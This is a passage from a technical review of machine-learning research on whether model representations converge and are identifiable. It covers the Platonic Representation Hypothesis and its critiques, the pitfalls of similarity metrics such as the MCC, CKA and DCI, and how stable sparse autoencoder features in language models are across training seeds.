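In 2026, three groups of researchers questioned what these results show. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some measures of similarity increase with model size even when the representations are unrelated. One is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all pairs of examples and ranges from 0 to 1. For two unrelated sets of 1,024 random vectors with independent, normally distributed coordinates, CKA is about 0.06 on average when each vector has 64 coordinates and about 0.5 when each has 1,024. Larger models also have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, which tends to rise by chance as the number of pairs grows.

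Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures, then recomputing the best match. They repeated this many times and set the new zero at a score that only about 5% of the shuffles exceeded. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, this correction reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which examples are near one another, but not on the distances between them, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

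Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, objected that these neighbours aren't very near, since ten out of 1,024 is about 1% of the collection. In such a small collection, two models may both choose a picture of a car as the neighbour of another car only because nothing is closer. With millions of pictures, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car.

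Enlarging the collection to 15 million examples reduced the overlap between vision and language models' ten nearest neighbours from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in larger collections. The overlap between vision and language models remained stable when the number of neighbours was always 1% of the collection. The paper concludes that vision and language models share broad categories but not fine detail.

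Agreement between vision and language models could be low because captions may leave out much of what a picture shows. To test this, Koepke and colleagues generated captions of up to 500 words for a set of ImageNet photos. Longer captions increased agreement, but the gain stopped at 100 to 250 words. On a measure that compares how two models rank all the distances, agreement between vision and language models reached only 51–58% of the level between vision models.

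They also checked whether the trend has continued in newer language models, using 55 models in all. It has not continued on four benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, where a straight line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' overlap with a vision model less accurately than guessing the newer models' average would have. The trend partly continued on two measures closer to ordinary next-word prediction.

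*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) challenged the claim that only local structure converges. Gröger and colleagues had compared a local measure that ignores exact distances with global measures that use them. To separate the effect of scale from the effect of using exact distances, the paper introduced a global measure that ignores exact distances. This measure connects all the examples into a minimum spanning tree, the network of links with the smallest total length, and counts how many links two models' trees share. After calibration, this overlap also increased with the models' ability.

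Requiring the linked examples to be equally far apart in both models weakened the trend. This is unsurprising under the strictest requirement, where a 1% difference in length reduces a link's weight to almost zero. The middle setting is more informative because the same difference reduces the weight only to 0.37.

### A lattice of criteria

Shi and colleagues argue that these studies conflict because they use criteria of different strength. An alignment criterion specifies what to compare (for example, neighbours, spanning trees or distances), the scale and tolerance of the comparison, and how to combine the layers. One criterion is stronger than another if every pair of models that meets it also meets the other.

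Suppose three photos are 3, 4 and 5 apart in one model and 9, 16 and 25 apart in another. The nearest neighbours and the spanning tree are the same in both models, but no rescaling makes the distances equal. Exact agreement on distances is therefore a stronger criterion than exact agreement on neighbours or trees. Neither of those two is stronger than the other, because two models can have the same tree and different lists of neighbours, or the reverse. Ordered by strength, the criteria form a lattice. The Platonic hypothesis is a claim about one of the stronger criteria, but its main evidence is neighbour overlap, one of the weaker ones.

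Shi and colleagues' experiments support parts of each study and weaken others. When they enlarged a collection of captioned photos from 256 to 16,384, the typical overlap between the ten nearest neighbours in vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. The overlap between Pythia-410M models trained from different seeds hardly changed. As in Koepke and colleagues' study, the overlap between vision and language models was nearly stable when the number of neighbours was a fixed share of the collection. They attribute at least part of the fall to the change of scale, since a fixed number of neighbours covers shorter distances as the collection grows.

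The spanning trees reflect less global structure than they appear to. Every tree links each example to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of those shared by vision and language models. The other shared links were more common than expected by chance in almost all pairs of models, but there was no clear evidence that they became more common in larger models.

Calibration also had side effects. The table gives the correlation between a language model's size and its best CKA match with vision models, averaged over the vision models.

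| Language models | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The correction depends on the pair of layers with the highest chance score, which may not be the pair with the best real match, so it can grow faster with model size than the score it corrects. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best match, calibrated CKA kept the direction of its trend in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. The evidence is limited because two of the families had only three sizes each.

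The trends also depend on how extreme values are handled. Huh and colleagues limit these values before comparing representations. Without this step, the trends for the middle layers of BLOOMZ reversed, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. This sensitivity to a seemingly minor choice weakens the evidence that larger models are converging.

### Shared bias, shared data or shared truth?

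The lattice describes how much two models have in common, but not why. Even if two models agreed on every distance, the cause could be a shared bias or shared data. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a similar objection to the Platonic hypothesis, criticising the inference from convergence between models to a single underlying reality.

Koepke and colleagues found that vision models agree with one another on fine detail, and so do language models, but the two groups disagree. If there were one correct set of distances between the examples, at most one group could have it, so agreement within the other would need an explanation other than correctness. Each group could instead be right about its own kind of input, since pictures and captions contain different information, but then there would be no single representation for all models to converge on.

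One can test for a shared bias by changing the training method and keeping the data, but the methods have to differ in substance. Reizinger and colleagues suggest that Huh and colleagues saw similar representations across many training objectives because those objectives were all forms of cross-entropy minimisation. The softmax theorem shows how models of that kind can agree for reasons that don't involve the factors.

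Shi and colleagues compared two contrastive losses. They proved that, in an idealised model, both losses would lead to the same order of distances, though not the same distances. But when they trained networks on up to 500,000 images from CIFAR-5m, none of the 64 pairs with different losses met the preset standard for agreement, even on neighbours. Changing the loss can therefore break agreement even when the data are the same. If networks still agree after such a change, a shared loss is a less likely explanation.

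Shared data are harder to rule out as the reason models agree. Suppose a collection of accurately captioned images shows white squares, with large ones always on the left and small ones always on the right. Image models and language models might then agree on a single coordinate that runs from "large and left" to "small and right". Comparing more models trained on this collection wouldn't reveal that size and position are separate factors, but a few images of large squares on the right could.

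Text and images from the internet probably contain many such coincidences. Koepke and colleagues describe the broad agreement between vision and language models as "expected from overlapping internet data". A better test would compare models trained on separately collected data with different accidental correlations. Even then, models trained on captions might agree on human categories rather than on the factors that produced the images, because people everywhere tend to notice and name similar things.

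The most direct evidence comes from tests that involve the factors themselves. Zietlow and colleagues kept the factors fixed and changed something else, which should have left a correct representation unchanged. One can also change a single factor and check whether only the corresponding coordinate responds. When nobody can control the factors, researchers may still be able to measure one. For example, they could measure the sizes of a few hundred cells in microscope images and check whether one coordinate predicts them, including in images from a different laboratory. This wouldn't show that the other coordinates are right, but it would be better evidence that the representation captures cell size than agreement among fifty more runs with the same bias.

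## How is each property measured, and when do the measures mislead?

Researchers measure agreement by aligning the representations of two runs and scoring the difference that remains. They measure correctness by comparing a representation with known factors. The most common score, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), is used for both, so a high MCC may mean that two runs agree or that one run recovered the known factors. It may also mean neither, because correlated factors and small samples can inflate it.

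### Aligning two runs

To compare two runs, researchers pass the same inputs through both encoders and look for the allowed transformation that brings one set of outputs closest to the other. As Klabunde and colleagues explain, the group of allowed transformations determines which differences don't affect the score.

For signed permutations, one correlates every coordinate of one run with every coordinate of the other, then looks for the one-to-one matching with the highest total. The Hungarian algorithm finds this matching without trying every possible order. The MCC is the average over the matched pairs:

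$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{1}{D}\,\max_{\pi}\,\sum_{i=1}^{D}\big|\mathrm{corr}\big(f_i,\, f'_{\pi(i)}\big)\big|$$

Here π is the matching, and $f$ and $f'$ are the two encoders. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so rescaling each coordinate separately also leaves the MCC unchanged. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) calls one-to-one matching the strictest notion of similarity between networks.

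For rigid motions, the standard method is Procrustes analysis. It shifts both representations to mean zero and finds the rotation or reflection that minimises the total squared distance between them. If $X$ and $Y$ are the shifted representations, with one row per input, and $Y^\top X = USV^\top$ is a singular value decomposition, then multiplying $Y$ by $UV^\top$ gives the exact solution. Harvey and colleagues proved that, for suitably normalised representations, the remaining distance limits how much linear decoders trained on the two representations differ on average.

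For linear maps, a common measure is R², the share of variance explained when least-squares regression predicts one run's coordinates from the other's. The regression has to work in both directions. If one run represents a white square's position and size and another represents only its position, the first predicts the second perfectly, but the size can't be predicted from the second. Canonical correlation analysis treats the two runs symmetrically.

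The table shows these scores for a made-up pair of runs. The first run has two independent coordinates, each uniform with variance 1, and the second is a transformed copy of it. The rotation score is the share of variance explained by the best rotation or reflection with one overall change of scale.

| Second run | MCC | Rotation score | Linear R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates swapped, one sign flipped | 1 | 1 | 1 |
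| Rotated by 45 degrees | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |
| Stretched and sheared: $2f_1 + f_2$ and $f_2$ | 0.95 | 0.83 | 1 |
| First coordinate cubed and rescaled to variance 1 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The stretched run has a higher MCC than the rotated one, even though only the rotation preserves distances. Identifying which transformation group relates two runs therefore requires comparing several scores.

In the last row, the MCC is higher than R² only because R² is a squared quantity. Taking the square root of each coordinate's R² before averaging gives 0.96 again. *Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (2022) points out that the MCC can never exceed this average. Using rank correlations instead of ordinary ones would raise the MCC in the last row to 1, because cubing doesn't change the order of values. But the two versions of the MCC were almost identical in the experiments of *Nonparametric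 Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023).

High correlations can also hide fairly large errors. If two coordinates have variance 1 and correlation $r$, their root-mean-square difference is $\sqrt{2(1-r)}$. A correlation of 0.9 gives a difference of 0.45 standard deviations, and 0.99 still gives 0.14. These are averages over inputs, whereas ε in the definitions is the largest error.

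### Fitting and scoring on different inputs

An alignment can overfit. Suppose two unrelated representations each have 512 coordinates, and we fit a regression from one to the other on 1,000 images. The average R² on those same images is about $512/999 = 0.51$, and with 1,000 coordinates the fit would normally be perfect. On new images, R² would be zero or below. Gröger and colleagues show that Procrustes scores for unrelated representations also rise as the number of coordinates grows relative to the number of examples.

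The remedy is to fit the alignment on one set of inputs and score it on another. This applies to one-to-one matchings as well as rotations and regressions, because choosing the best partner for each coordinate is also fitting.

One can estimate what unrelated representations would score by shuffling the inputs of one run, as Gröger and colleagues did with captions, and repeating the whole alignment. They also compute a p-value from many such shuffles by adding 1 to the number that score at least as high as the real pairing, then dividing by the number of shuffles plus 1. If none of 199 shuffles scores as high, the p-value is 0.005. A p-value this low is evidence that the representations have something in common, though they may still be far from equal.

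### How one score came to measure two things

*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) traces the use of the MCC in this field to a 2016 paper by Hyvärinen and Morioka, who used it to compare estimated sources with the true ones. Khemakhem, Monti and colleagues then used it in *ICE-BeeM* (2020) to compare training runs. They describe this experiment as the first of its kind in the recent identifiability literature, which had relied on simulated data with known factors.

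ICE-BeeM models how likely each image is, given its label. It takes the dot product of an image representation and a label representation. A version of the softmax theorem applies, so if two models give the same probabilities, their representations agree up to a linear map. Under further conditions, their image representations differ only in the order, scale and shift of the coordinates. The paper calls these cases weak and strong identifiability.

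To test this, the researchers trained the model from 20 seeds on each of the image datasets MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They measured strong identifiability by computing the MCC between runs directly, and weak identifiability by computing it after aligning the runs with canonical correlation analysis. They fitted the alignments on half of the test images and scored them on the other half. The runs agreed more closely than those of a similar model trained without labels.

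Their appendix distinguishes two uses of the MCC. When the factors are known, a high value means the model has recovered them. When they are unknown, a consistently high value means changing the seed doesn't change the representation much. But the appendix also suggests that the model learns features "faithful to the unknown factors of variation", because its representation helped to classify digits and objects left out of training. Neither the agreement between runs nor the classification results support that conclusion. With the network used for the seed comparison on MNIST, the model trained without labels classified the new digits slightly better than the one trained with labels (97.8% against 97.2%).

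Other researchers adopted the comparison between seeds. *I Don't Need u* (2021), for example, uses the weak and strong versions to check whether reruns of variational autoencoders agree. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) use "pairwise MCC" for comparing two runs and "ground-truth MCC" for comparing a run with the true features. The earlier PCA example has a pairwise MCC of 1 and a ground-truth MCC of 0.85.

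### Comparing a representation with known factors

Measuring correctness means comparing the learned representation with the known factors instead of with a second run. The MCC then tests whether each factor has its own coordinate, and R² tests whether a linear map recovers the factors. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) uses the MCC when the theorem it tests is about recovering individual factors, and R² after alignment when the theorem is about a weaker kind of recovery.

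DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. It starts with a probe, a small model trained to predict each factor from the representation, and records how important each coordinate is for each prediction. Let $p_{j|i}$ be the share of coordinate $i$'s total importance that goes to factor $j$, and let $d$ be the number of factors. The disentanglement score of the coordinate is

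$$D_i = 1 + \frac{1}{\log d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} p_{j|i}\log p_{j|i}$$

A coordinate's disentanglement score is 1 if the coordinate matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The overall score is an average weighted by each coordinate's total importance. Completeness applies the same idea to each factor, measuring how much its prediction relies on a single coordinate. Informativeness measures how accurately the coordinates predict the factors.

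Scores from datasets with different numbers of factors aren't directly comparable. A coordinate whose importance is split 80% to 20% between two factors scores 0.28 if the dataset has only those two factors and 0.69 if it has five, although the coordinate is equally mixed in both cases.

The modularity scores that Nelson and colleagues reported for autoencoders with ICA come from InfoMEC, which also measures compactness (whether each factor is in only one coordinate) and explicitness (whether the representation captures all the information about the factors). On compactness, which Nelson and colleagues consider less important, the autoencoder with ICA averaged 0.40, below the β-VAE's 0.55, even though it had higher modularity. ICA had therefore brought each coordinate closer to encoding a single factor, but the factors were still spread over several coordinates.

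### Testing the scores themselves

In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) examined when these scores can be trusted. They reviewed 62 papers on related topics from 2020 to 2025, of which 25 used the MCC, 9 used R² and 2 used DCI.

Each test is classified by its factors and its encoder. The factors may be independent, correlated, or exact functions of one another (as voltage is of current and resistance). The encoder's coordinates may be rescaled factors, nonlinear transformations of single factors, or linear mixtures of factors, and there may be more or fewer coordinates than factors.

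Instead of training encoders, they drew factors at random and applied a known transformation to them. They therefore knew what each score should be, and any wrong score had to come from the metric rather than from training. Most experiments used 1,000 samples, five factors and five seeds. For R² and DCI, they trained the probes on 80% of the samples and tested them on the rest.

The MCC, R² and DCI were all reliable when the factors were independent, there were as many coordinates as factors, and the sample was large. Each failed in at least one setting where these conditions were not all met.

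### Correlated factors

The MCC reached 0.97 for representations that mixed the factors, because the factors themselves were correlated. A small case from Joshi and colleagues' derivation shows why. Suppose that two factors have variance 1 and correlation ρ, and that the coordinates are $u_1 + 0.9u_2$ and $0.9u_1 + u_2$. Each coordinate is nearly an equal mixture, and the MCC is

$$\frac{1 + 0.9\rho}{\sqrt{1.81 + 1.8\rho}}$$

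| Correlation between the factors | MCC |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 |
| 0.99 | 0.998 |

The encoder is the same in every row. If large squares are nearly always on the right, any mixture of size and position correlates strongly with both.

By contrast, DCI's disentanglement score was close to zero for almost any linear mixture, so a representation that contained all the factors was hard to tell from a useless one. InfoMEC's modularity scores followed a similar pattern but were even lower.

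Joshi and colleagues recommend R² for correlated factors, which doesn't depend on the correlation. But R² is 1 in every row of the table, as it would be if each coordinate matched a single factor, so it can't replace the MCC as a test of individual coordinates. When the relationship is linear, one could instead regress each coordinate on all the factors together. The weights would be 1 and 0.9 whatever the correlation, which shows the mixing, though estimating them takes more data as ρ approaches 1.

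### Lost factors and extra coordinates

Suppose a representation contains a perfect copy of one of ten independent factors and nothing about the other nine. Joshi and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, DCI's disentanglement and completeness scores are then both 1. No coordinate has any importance for predicting the nine lost factors, so those factors have no weight in the averages. Informativeness would be low, which is a good reason to report all three scores.

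The paper's experiments are less consistent on this point. An opening figure shows a perfect disentanglement score when nine of ten factors are lost, but the caption of a later figure describes a steady decline as factors disappear. The type of probe may explain the difference. With some probes, the importances add up to 1 for every factor, even one the probe can't predict, so the lost factors affect the average.

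In the same experiment, the MCC stayed at 1 even when the representation had only one coordinate, because it averaged only over matched pairs. Dividing by the number of factors instead would give 0.1. R² correctly fell in proportion to the number of factors kept. It stayed near 1 when the lost factor was the cube of one that remained, because the lost factor could still be recovered. But when the lost factor depended on two others together, none of the scores reflected its redundancy.

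Extra coordinates cause different errors in the disentanglement score and the MCC. For linear mixtures of five factors, the disentanglement score rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 times as many coordinates as factors to about 0.80 with ten times as many. For a representation that spread each factor over its own group of coordinates, the MCC fell from about 0.85 to 0.65 as the groups grew from two coordinates to ten. Each factor could still be fully recovered from its group, but no single coordinate followed it closely.

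### Scores for random numbers

A representation made of random numbers should score zero. Its MCC is higher because the matching picks out the largest chance correlations. With $n$ samples, the correlation between two unrelated quantities is roughly Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt n$. If a factor can choose its partner from $m$ coordinates, the best of these chance correlations is about

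$$\sqrt{\frac{2\log m}{n}}$$

where log is the natural logarithm. Averaging over the factors leaves this almost unchanged if there are many more coordinates than factors. For 65,536 coordinates and 1,000 samples, $\log m$ is 11.1, and the chance level is $\sqrt{22.2/1000} \approx 0.15$.

Joshi and colleagues conclude that the ratio $m/n$ governs this inflation and advise against trusting the MCC when the ratio is above 0.1. Their formula doesn't support that rule, because $m$ appears only inside a logarithm.

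| Coordinates | Samples | Ratio | Chance level from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.21 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.11 |
| 65,536 | 1,000 | 66 | 0.15 |
| 65,536 | 100 | 655 | 0.47 |

Their most striking result is an MCC of 0.83 for pure noise, with a ratio of 0.5 and as many coordinates as factors. Since they used at most 20 factors, they had at most 40 samples. The formula is only approximate for samples this small and gives values that are too low. With hundreds of samples or more, the number of samples matters much more than the ratio.

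Even so, a chance level of 0.15 matters when real scores are low. Choosing the matching and the signs on half of the samples and computing the correlations on the other half removes this bias, because chance correlations average to zero on the second half. De Varda and colleagues did this when they paired neurons across language models, so chance matching doesn't explain their average correlation of 0.27.

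Other scores also have a chance level. For random representations, DCI's disentanglement score rose moderately when samples were scarce, and scores based on mutual information, including InfoMEC, were clearly above zero. The mutual information gap, which Zietlow and colleagues used in their experiment with altered images, was also below 1 for a perfect representation of independent factors. R² stayed close to zero for random representations because it was computed on held-out samples.

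### Which failures affect comparisons between runs?

Chance matching affects pairs of runs in the same way, since each coordinate of one run can be matched to any coordinate of the other. ICE-BeeM's representations had one coordinate per pixel value in the image, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10. With 5,000 images, the ratio of coordinates to images is 0.6, far above Joshi and colleagues' limit. But the formula gives a chance level of only 0.06, and the ICE-BeeM researchers had chosen the matching on separate images anyway.

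Correlation between the coordinates of a single run also inflates the pairwise MCC. If most coordinates in both runs rise with the brightness of the image, almost any matching will score well. One can check for this by applying a random rotation to one run and computing the MCC again. If the score barely falls, the original score was not evidence that individual coordinates agree. Whitening both runs before computing the MCC removes the correlations but can magnify noise.

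Runs that all lose the same factor do agree, so losing factors isn't an error when measuring agreement. It becomes a problem when the runs have different numbers of coordinates and the MCC covers only the matched pairs. A run with 50 coordinates could perfectly match half of a run with 100 and score 1, although the larger run contains much that the smaller one lacks.

DCI and InfoMEC require known factors, so their failures affect only claims about correctness. One could use the coordinates of a second run as the factors, but these scores are unreliable when coordinates are correlated or more numerous than needed, as they often are in networks.

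### A protocol for reporting each property

For agreement between runs:

1. State the layer, the number of runs and the allowed transformations, and give the score of the worst pair as well as the average. The definition covers every pair of minimisers.
2. Fit every step of the alignment on one set of inputs, including any PCA, whitening or matching, and compute the scores on another.
3. Report the scores for signed permutations, rigid motions and linear maps side by side, along with the scores after shuffling the inputs of one run.
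4. Give the average and the largest error on the held-out inputs, in standard deviations.

For recovery of known factors:

1. List the factors and their correlations in the test data.
2. Use R² for claims about linear recovery. For claims about single coordinates, add the MCC and, if the factors are correlated, the weights from predicting each coordinate from all the factors.
3. Show the result for each factor separately and count a missing factor as zero.
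4. Compute the same scores for random numbers with the same number of coordinates and samples.
5. Score every run, including the bad ones. If a researcher used the known factors to choose the settings, say so.

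## What does the distinction change for features found inside language models?

Researchers usually look for concepts inside a language model with sparse autoencoders. They need to know whether this method would find the same concepts again and whether the model uses them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of this research, lists instability across seeds and failure to recover the true features as separate concerns. So far, sparse autoencoders trained with different seeds have learned only partly the same features, and tests with known concepts show that adjusting one feature often changes several concepts.

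### A dictionary of directions

From a layer's vector $h$ for one token, a sparse autoencoder computes its long, mostly zero list $z$ and the reconstruction $\hat h$:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in the layer's space, so the autoencoder rebuilds $h$ by adding a few of these directions in the amounts listed in $z$. The set of directions is the dictionary, and one coordinate of $z$ with its direction is a feature. Dictionaries are wide because researchers suspect that models store more concepts than they have coordinates. To find out what a feature stands for, a person or another language model reads the texts that activate it most and writes a description, such as "adverbs that express frequency".

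There are two common ways to keep $z$ sparse. A TopK autoencoder keeps the $k$ largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. An L1 autoencoder adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the numbers in $z$.

The language model's vectors are the data, and $z$ is the representation. The language model stays fixed, so whether its layers agree across training runs is a separate question. The dictionary is statistically identifiable if all minimisers of the autoencoder's loss have the same directions, apart from their order. It is structurally identifiable if those directions are the ones the language model uses to represent its concepts.

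### When only one dictionary fits

Song and colleagues adapt a theorem that would give both properties. It assumes that every vector is a sum of at most $k$ features, and that two different lists with at most $k$ active features never produce the same vector (the spark condition). For example, three features in a plane might point right, up, and diagonally between them. If only one feature is active at a time, every vector has a single explanation. If two can be active, the vector (1, 1) could be "right" plus "up" or the diagonal alone, so the condition fails.

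When the condition holds and the vectors are varied enough, only one dictionary fits them perfectly, up to order and scale. If the model builds its vectors this way, that dictionary is also the correct one.

The theorem guarantees little for real models. With $d$ features, $k$ of them active at a time, its set of sufficiently varied vectors has $k\binom{d}{k}^2$ members. In one setting that Song and colleagues used, with 16,384 features and 20 active, the set would have about $10^{133}$ members, whereas they trained on 500 million tokens. Far fewer vectors may be enough in practice. A more serious problem is that the theorem requires perfect reconstruction, which real dictionaries don't achieve.

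More data wouldn't make the dictionary unique either. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that dictionaries trained on different amounts of data converge to the same features if training reaches the minimum and all minimisers share the same features. The second condition is statistical identifiability, which they have to assume.

### Does another seed give the same dictionary?

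Paulo and Belrose (2025, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*) trained pairs of TopK autoencoders on the same vectors in the same order, changing only the starting weights. They matched the features one to one, first by encoder weights and then separately by decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) applied a similar test to a tiny dictionary trained on whole sentences.

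| Language model | Features in the dictionary | Shared between two seeds |
|---|---|---|
| ORZ-7B | 15 | 93% |
| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | 30% |

Both the models and the dictionaries differ, but Paulo and Belrose also found less overlap between larger dictionaries when they kept the model fixed. When they trained nine autoencoders on Pythia-160M with different random seeds, about 35% of an autoencoder's features appeared in none of the other eight.

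The cosine threshold of 0.7 is far above chance, which would give a best match of about 0.16 here. It is still loose, because two directions with a cosine of 0.7 are about 45 degrees apart.

Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the loss having many local minima. If they are right, the runs stop at different minima, and the global minimum could still be unique. The results therefore don't disprove statistical identifiability in the strict sense. Either way, a researcher with one trained dictionary can't assume that another run would find the same features.

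Song and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that researchers should make consistency across runs a standard test, because it would let them reproduce findings and reuse descriptions. They measure this consistency as the average absolute cosine similarity between the matched directions of two runs.

| Type of autoencoder | Pythia-160M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK (limits active features per batch) | 0.77 | 0.74 |
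| JumpReLU (learns a threshold for each feature) | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Standard (L1) | 0.47 | 0.57 |

These are the best scores from a range of settings, so an untuned autoencoder would probably score lower. An average similarity is also hard to compare with the share of features that match. If 60% of the pairs matched perfectly and the rest had a similarity of 0.5, the average would be 0.8, although 40% of the features would fail Paulo and Belrose's test. The Pythia dictionary did better than in this example, with 83% of its pairs at a similarity of 0.58 or above. It was half the size of Paulo and Belrose's, which may explain part of the difference.

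The two papers also disagree about which type of autoencoder is more stable. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with L1 than with TopK, and Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found the same on GPT-2. With about 60 active features, 81% of the L1 features reappeared in nearly every run, against 52% for TopK. But the L1 autoencoder explained less of the variance in the vectors (83% against 89%). Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, mention dead features, which never activate, as a possible reason for the disagreement. Song and colleagues' standard autoencoders had many dead features, which are unlikely to have good matches in another run.

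Two dictionaries can reconstruct a model's activations about equally well and still share few features. Ghosh and colleagues compared dictionaries trained on small amounts of data with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. For a BatchTopK autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, 5 million tokens were enough for reconstruction close to the reference's, but only 2% of the features matched under a strict test. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. Longer training helps only up to a point. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained on up to 10 billion tokens, the share of features that almost never reappeared levelled off at about 8%.

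### Descriptions that don't carry over

An unstable feature can still have a convincing description. In one of Paulo and Belrose's dictionaries, a feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, scoring 0.87 out of 1. The closest available partner in the other run responded to single characters or short groups of letters inside longer words, and the two directions were nearly perpendicular.

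Song and colleagues measured this more systematically. They had a language model describe both features in a matched pair and rate the similarity of the descriptions from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine similarity of 0.58 or more averaged 8.3, and pairs below 0.11 averaged 1.7. Rare features were the least stable, with an average similarity between runs of 0.51 for the rarest group and 0.96 for the most common.

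This makes descriptions hard to maintain. If a team described all 32,768 features of the Pythia dictionary and then retrained it, about 19,000 of the described features would have no reliable counterpart in the new run. It also limits what researchers can conclude from a missing feature. Paulo and Belrose mention the hope that a complete list of features would let researchers check that "a model will never lie", but a dictionary with no feature for lying might have had one if it had been trained with another seed.

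A good description isn't evidence that the model uses the concept either. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. Many features still had descriptions with high scores, but few of them reappeared across seeds, so in this case checking stability revealed a problem that the descriptions did not.

### Stability from a shared start

Restricting the autoencoder is one way to improve stability. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) requires the dot product of each feature's encoder weights and decoder direction to equal 1. The idea comes from a case with one feature and one training vector $h$. Perfect reconstruction then means $h = (w_{\text{enc}} \cdot h)\,w_{\text{dec}}$, so $h$ must be a multiple of $w_{\text{dec}}$, and the equation holds only if $w_{\text{enc}} \cdot w_{\text{dec}} = 1$.

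They tested this on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with about 65,000 features. For each feature in one run, they found the most similar direction in the other, then averaged the similarities. Aligned TopK dictionaries were closer to each other than ordinary ones were throughout training. Reconstruction also improved, and dead features almost disappeared, which may account for part of the gain in stability.

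The constraint can't make the dictionary unique by itself, because it removes only one degree of freedom from each feature's encoder weights, leaving 2,303 on Gemma 2 2B. But the runs started from different weights, so their closer agreement is evidence that training with the constraint leads to more similar dictionaries.

The same paper warns that this isn't true of archetypal autoencoders, which Fel and colleagues proposed in 2025 as a remedy for instability. Each direction in these autoencoders has to be a weighted average of representative data points, usually the centres of clusters in the data. In the published comparisons, every run started with the same cluster centres as its dictionary, so the distance between runs was zero before training began.

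*Ablating Archetypes* separates the effect of the constraint from that of the shared start. The table gives the distance between two trained dictionaries, defined as 1 minus the average cosine similarity after one-to-one matching.

| Autoencoder | Starting dictionary | Distance, image model | Distance, Pythia-160M | Variance explained, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK | random | 0.433 | 0.200 | 94% |
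| Archetypal | shared cluster centres | 0.243 | 0.170 | 76% |
| Ordinary TopK | shared cluster centres | 0.068 | 0.112 | 91% |

With the same starting dictionary, the ordinary autoencoder was more stable than the archetypal one and reconstructed the vectors better. Brzozowski and Chung also gave archetypal autoencoders random starting dictionaries. After 50 million tokens, the average distance to the nearest match was still about 0.35, compared with 0.17 for ordinary ones. These experiments give little reason to think the archetypal constraint produced the published stability, but they covered only one layer of one language model and one class of images, so the constraint might help elsewhere.

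Agreement of this kind is almost no evidence of statistical identifiability, because runs that start from the same point may end at the same minimiser for that reason alone. As in the linear autoencoder, the starting point can determine which of many equally good solutions a run reaches, so comparing runs with different starting points is a better test.

The problem can also arise by accident. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind researchers that all the autoencoders in Gemma Scope, a large public collection, were trained from the same random seed. They suspect this explains why another study could match features so well between neighbouring layers.

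### Unstable features in stable subspaces

When a feature does not reappear in another training run, that run may still have found the same region of the layer's space but divided it into different features. Gerasimov and colleagues looked for this pattern in 96 TopK autoencoders trained on one layer of GPT-2. They called a feature stable if it had a match in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it had one in at most 5%. About half of the features were stable and a tenth were unstable. In other models and layers, the unstable share ranged from 0.5% to 47%.

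The unstable features mattered less for reconstruction and next-token prediction, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them to make up for their lower activity. Their descriptions were also more superficial. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of them, compared with 11% of the descriptions of stable features.

The directions of the unstable features were concentrated in fewer dimensions than those of the stable features. The main ones of these dimensions in one run accounted for the unstable features of other runs almost as well as for its own. A classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one run worked nearly as well on another.

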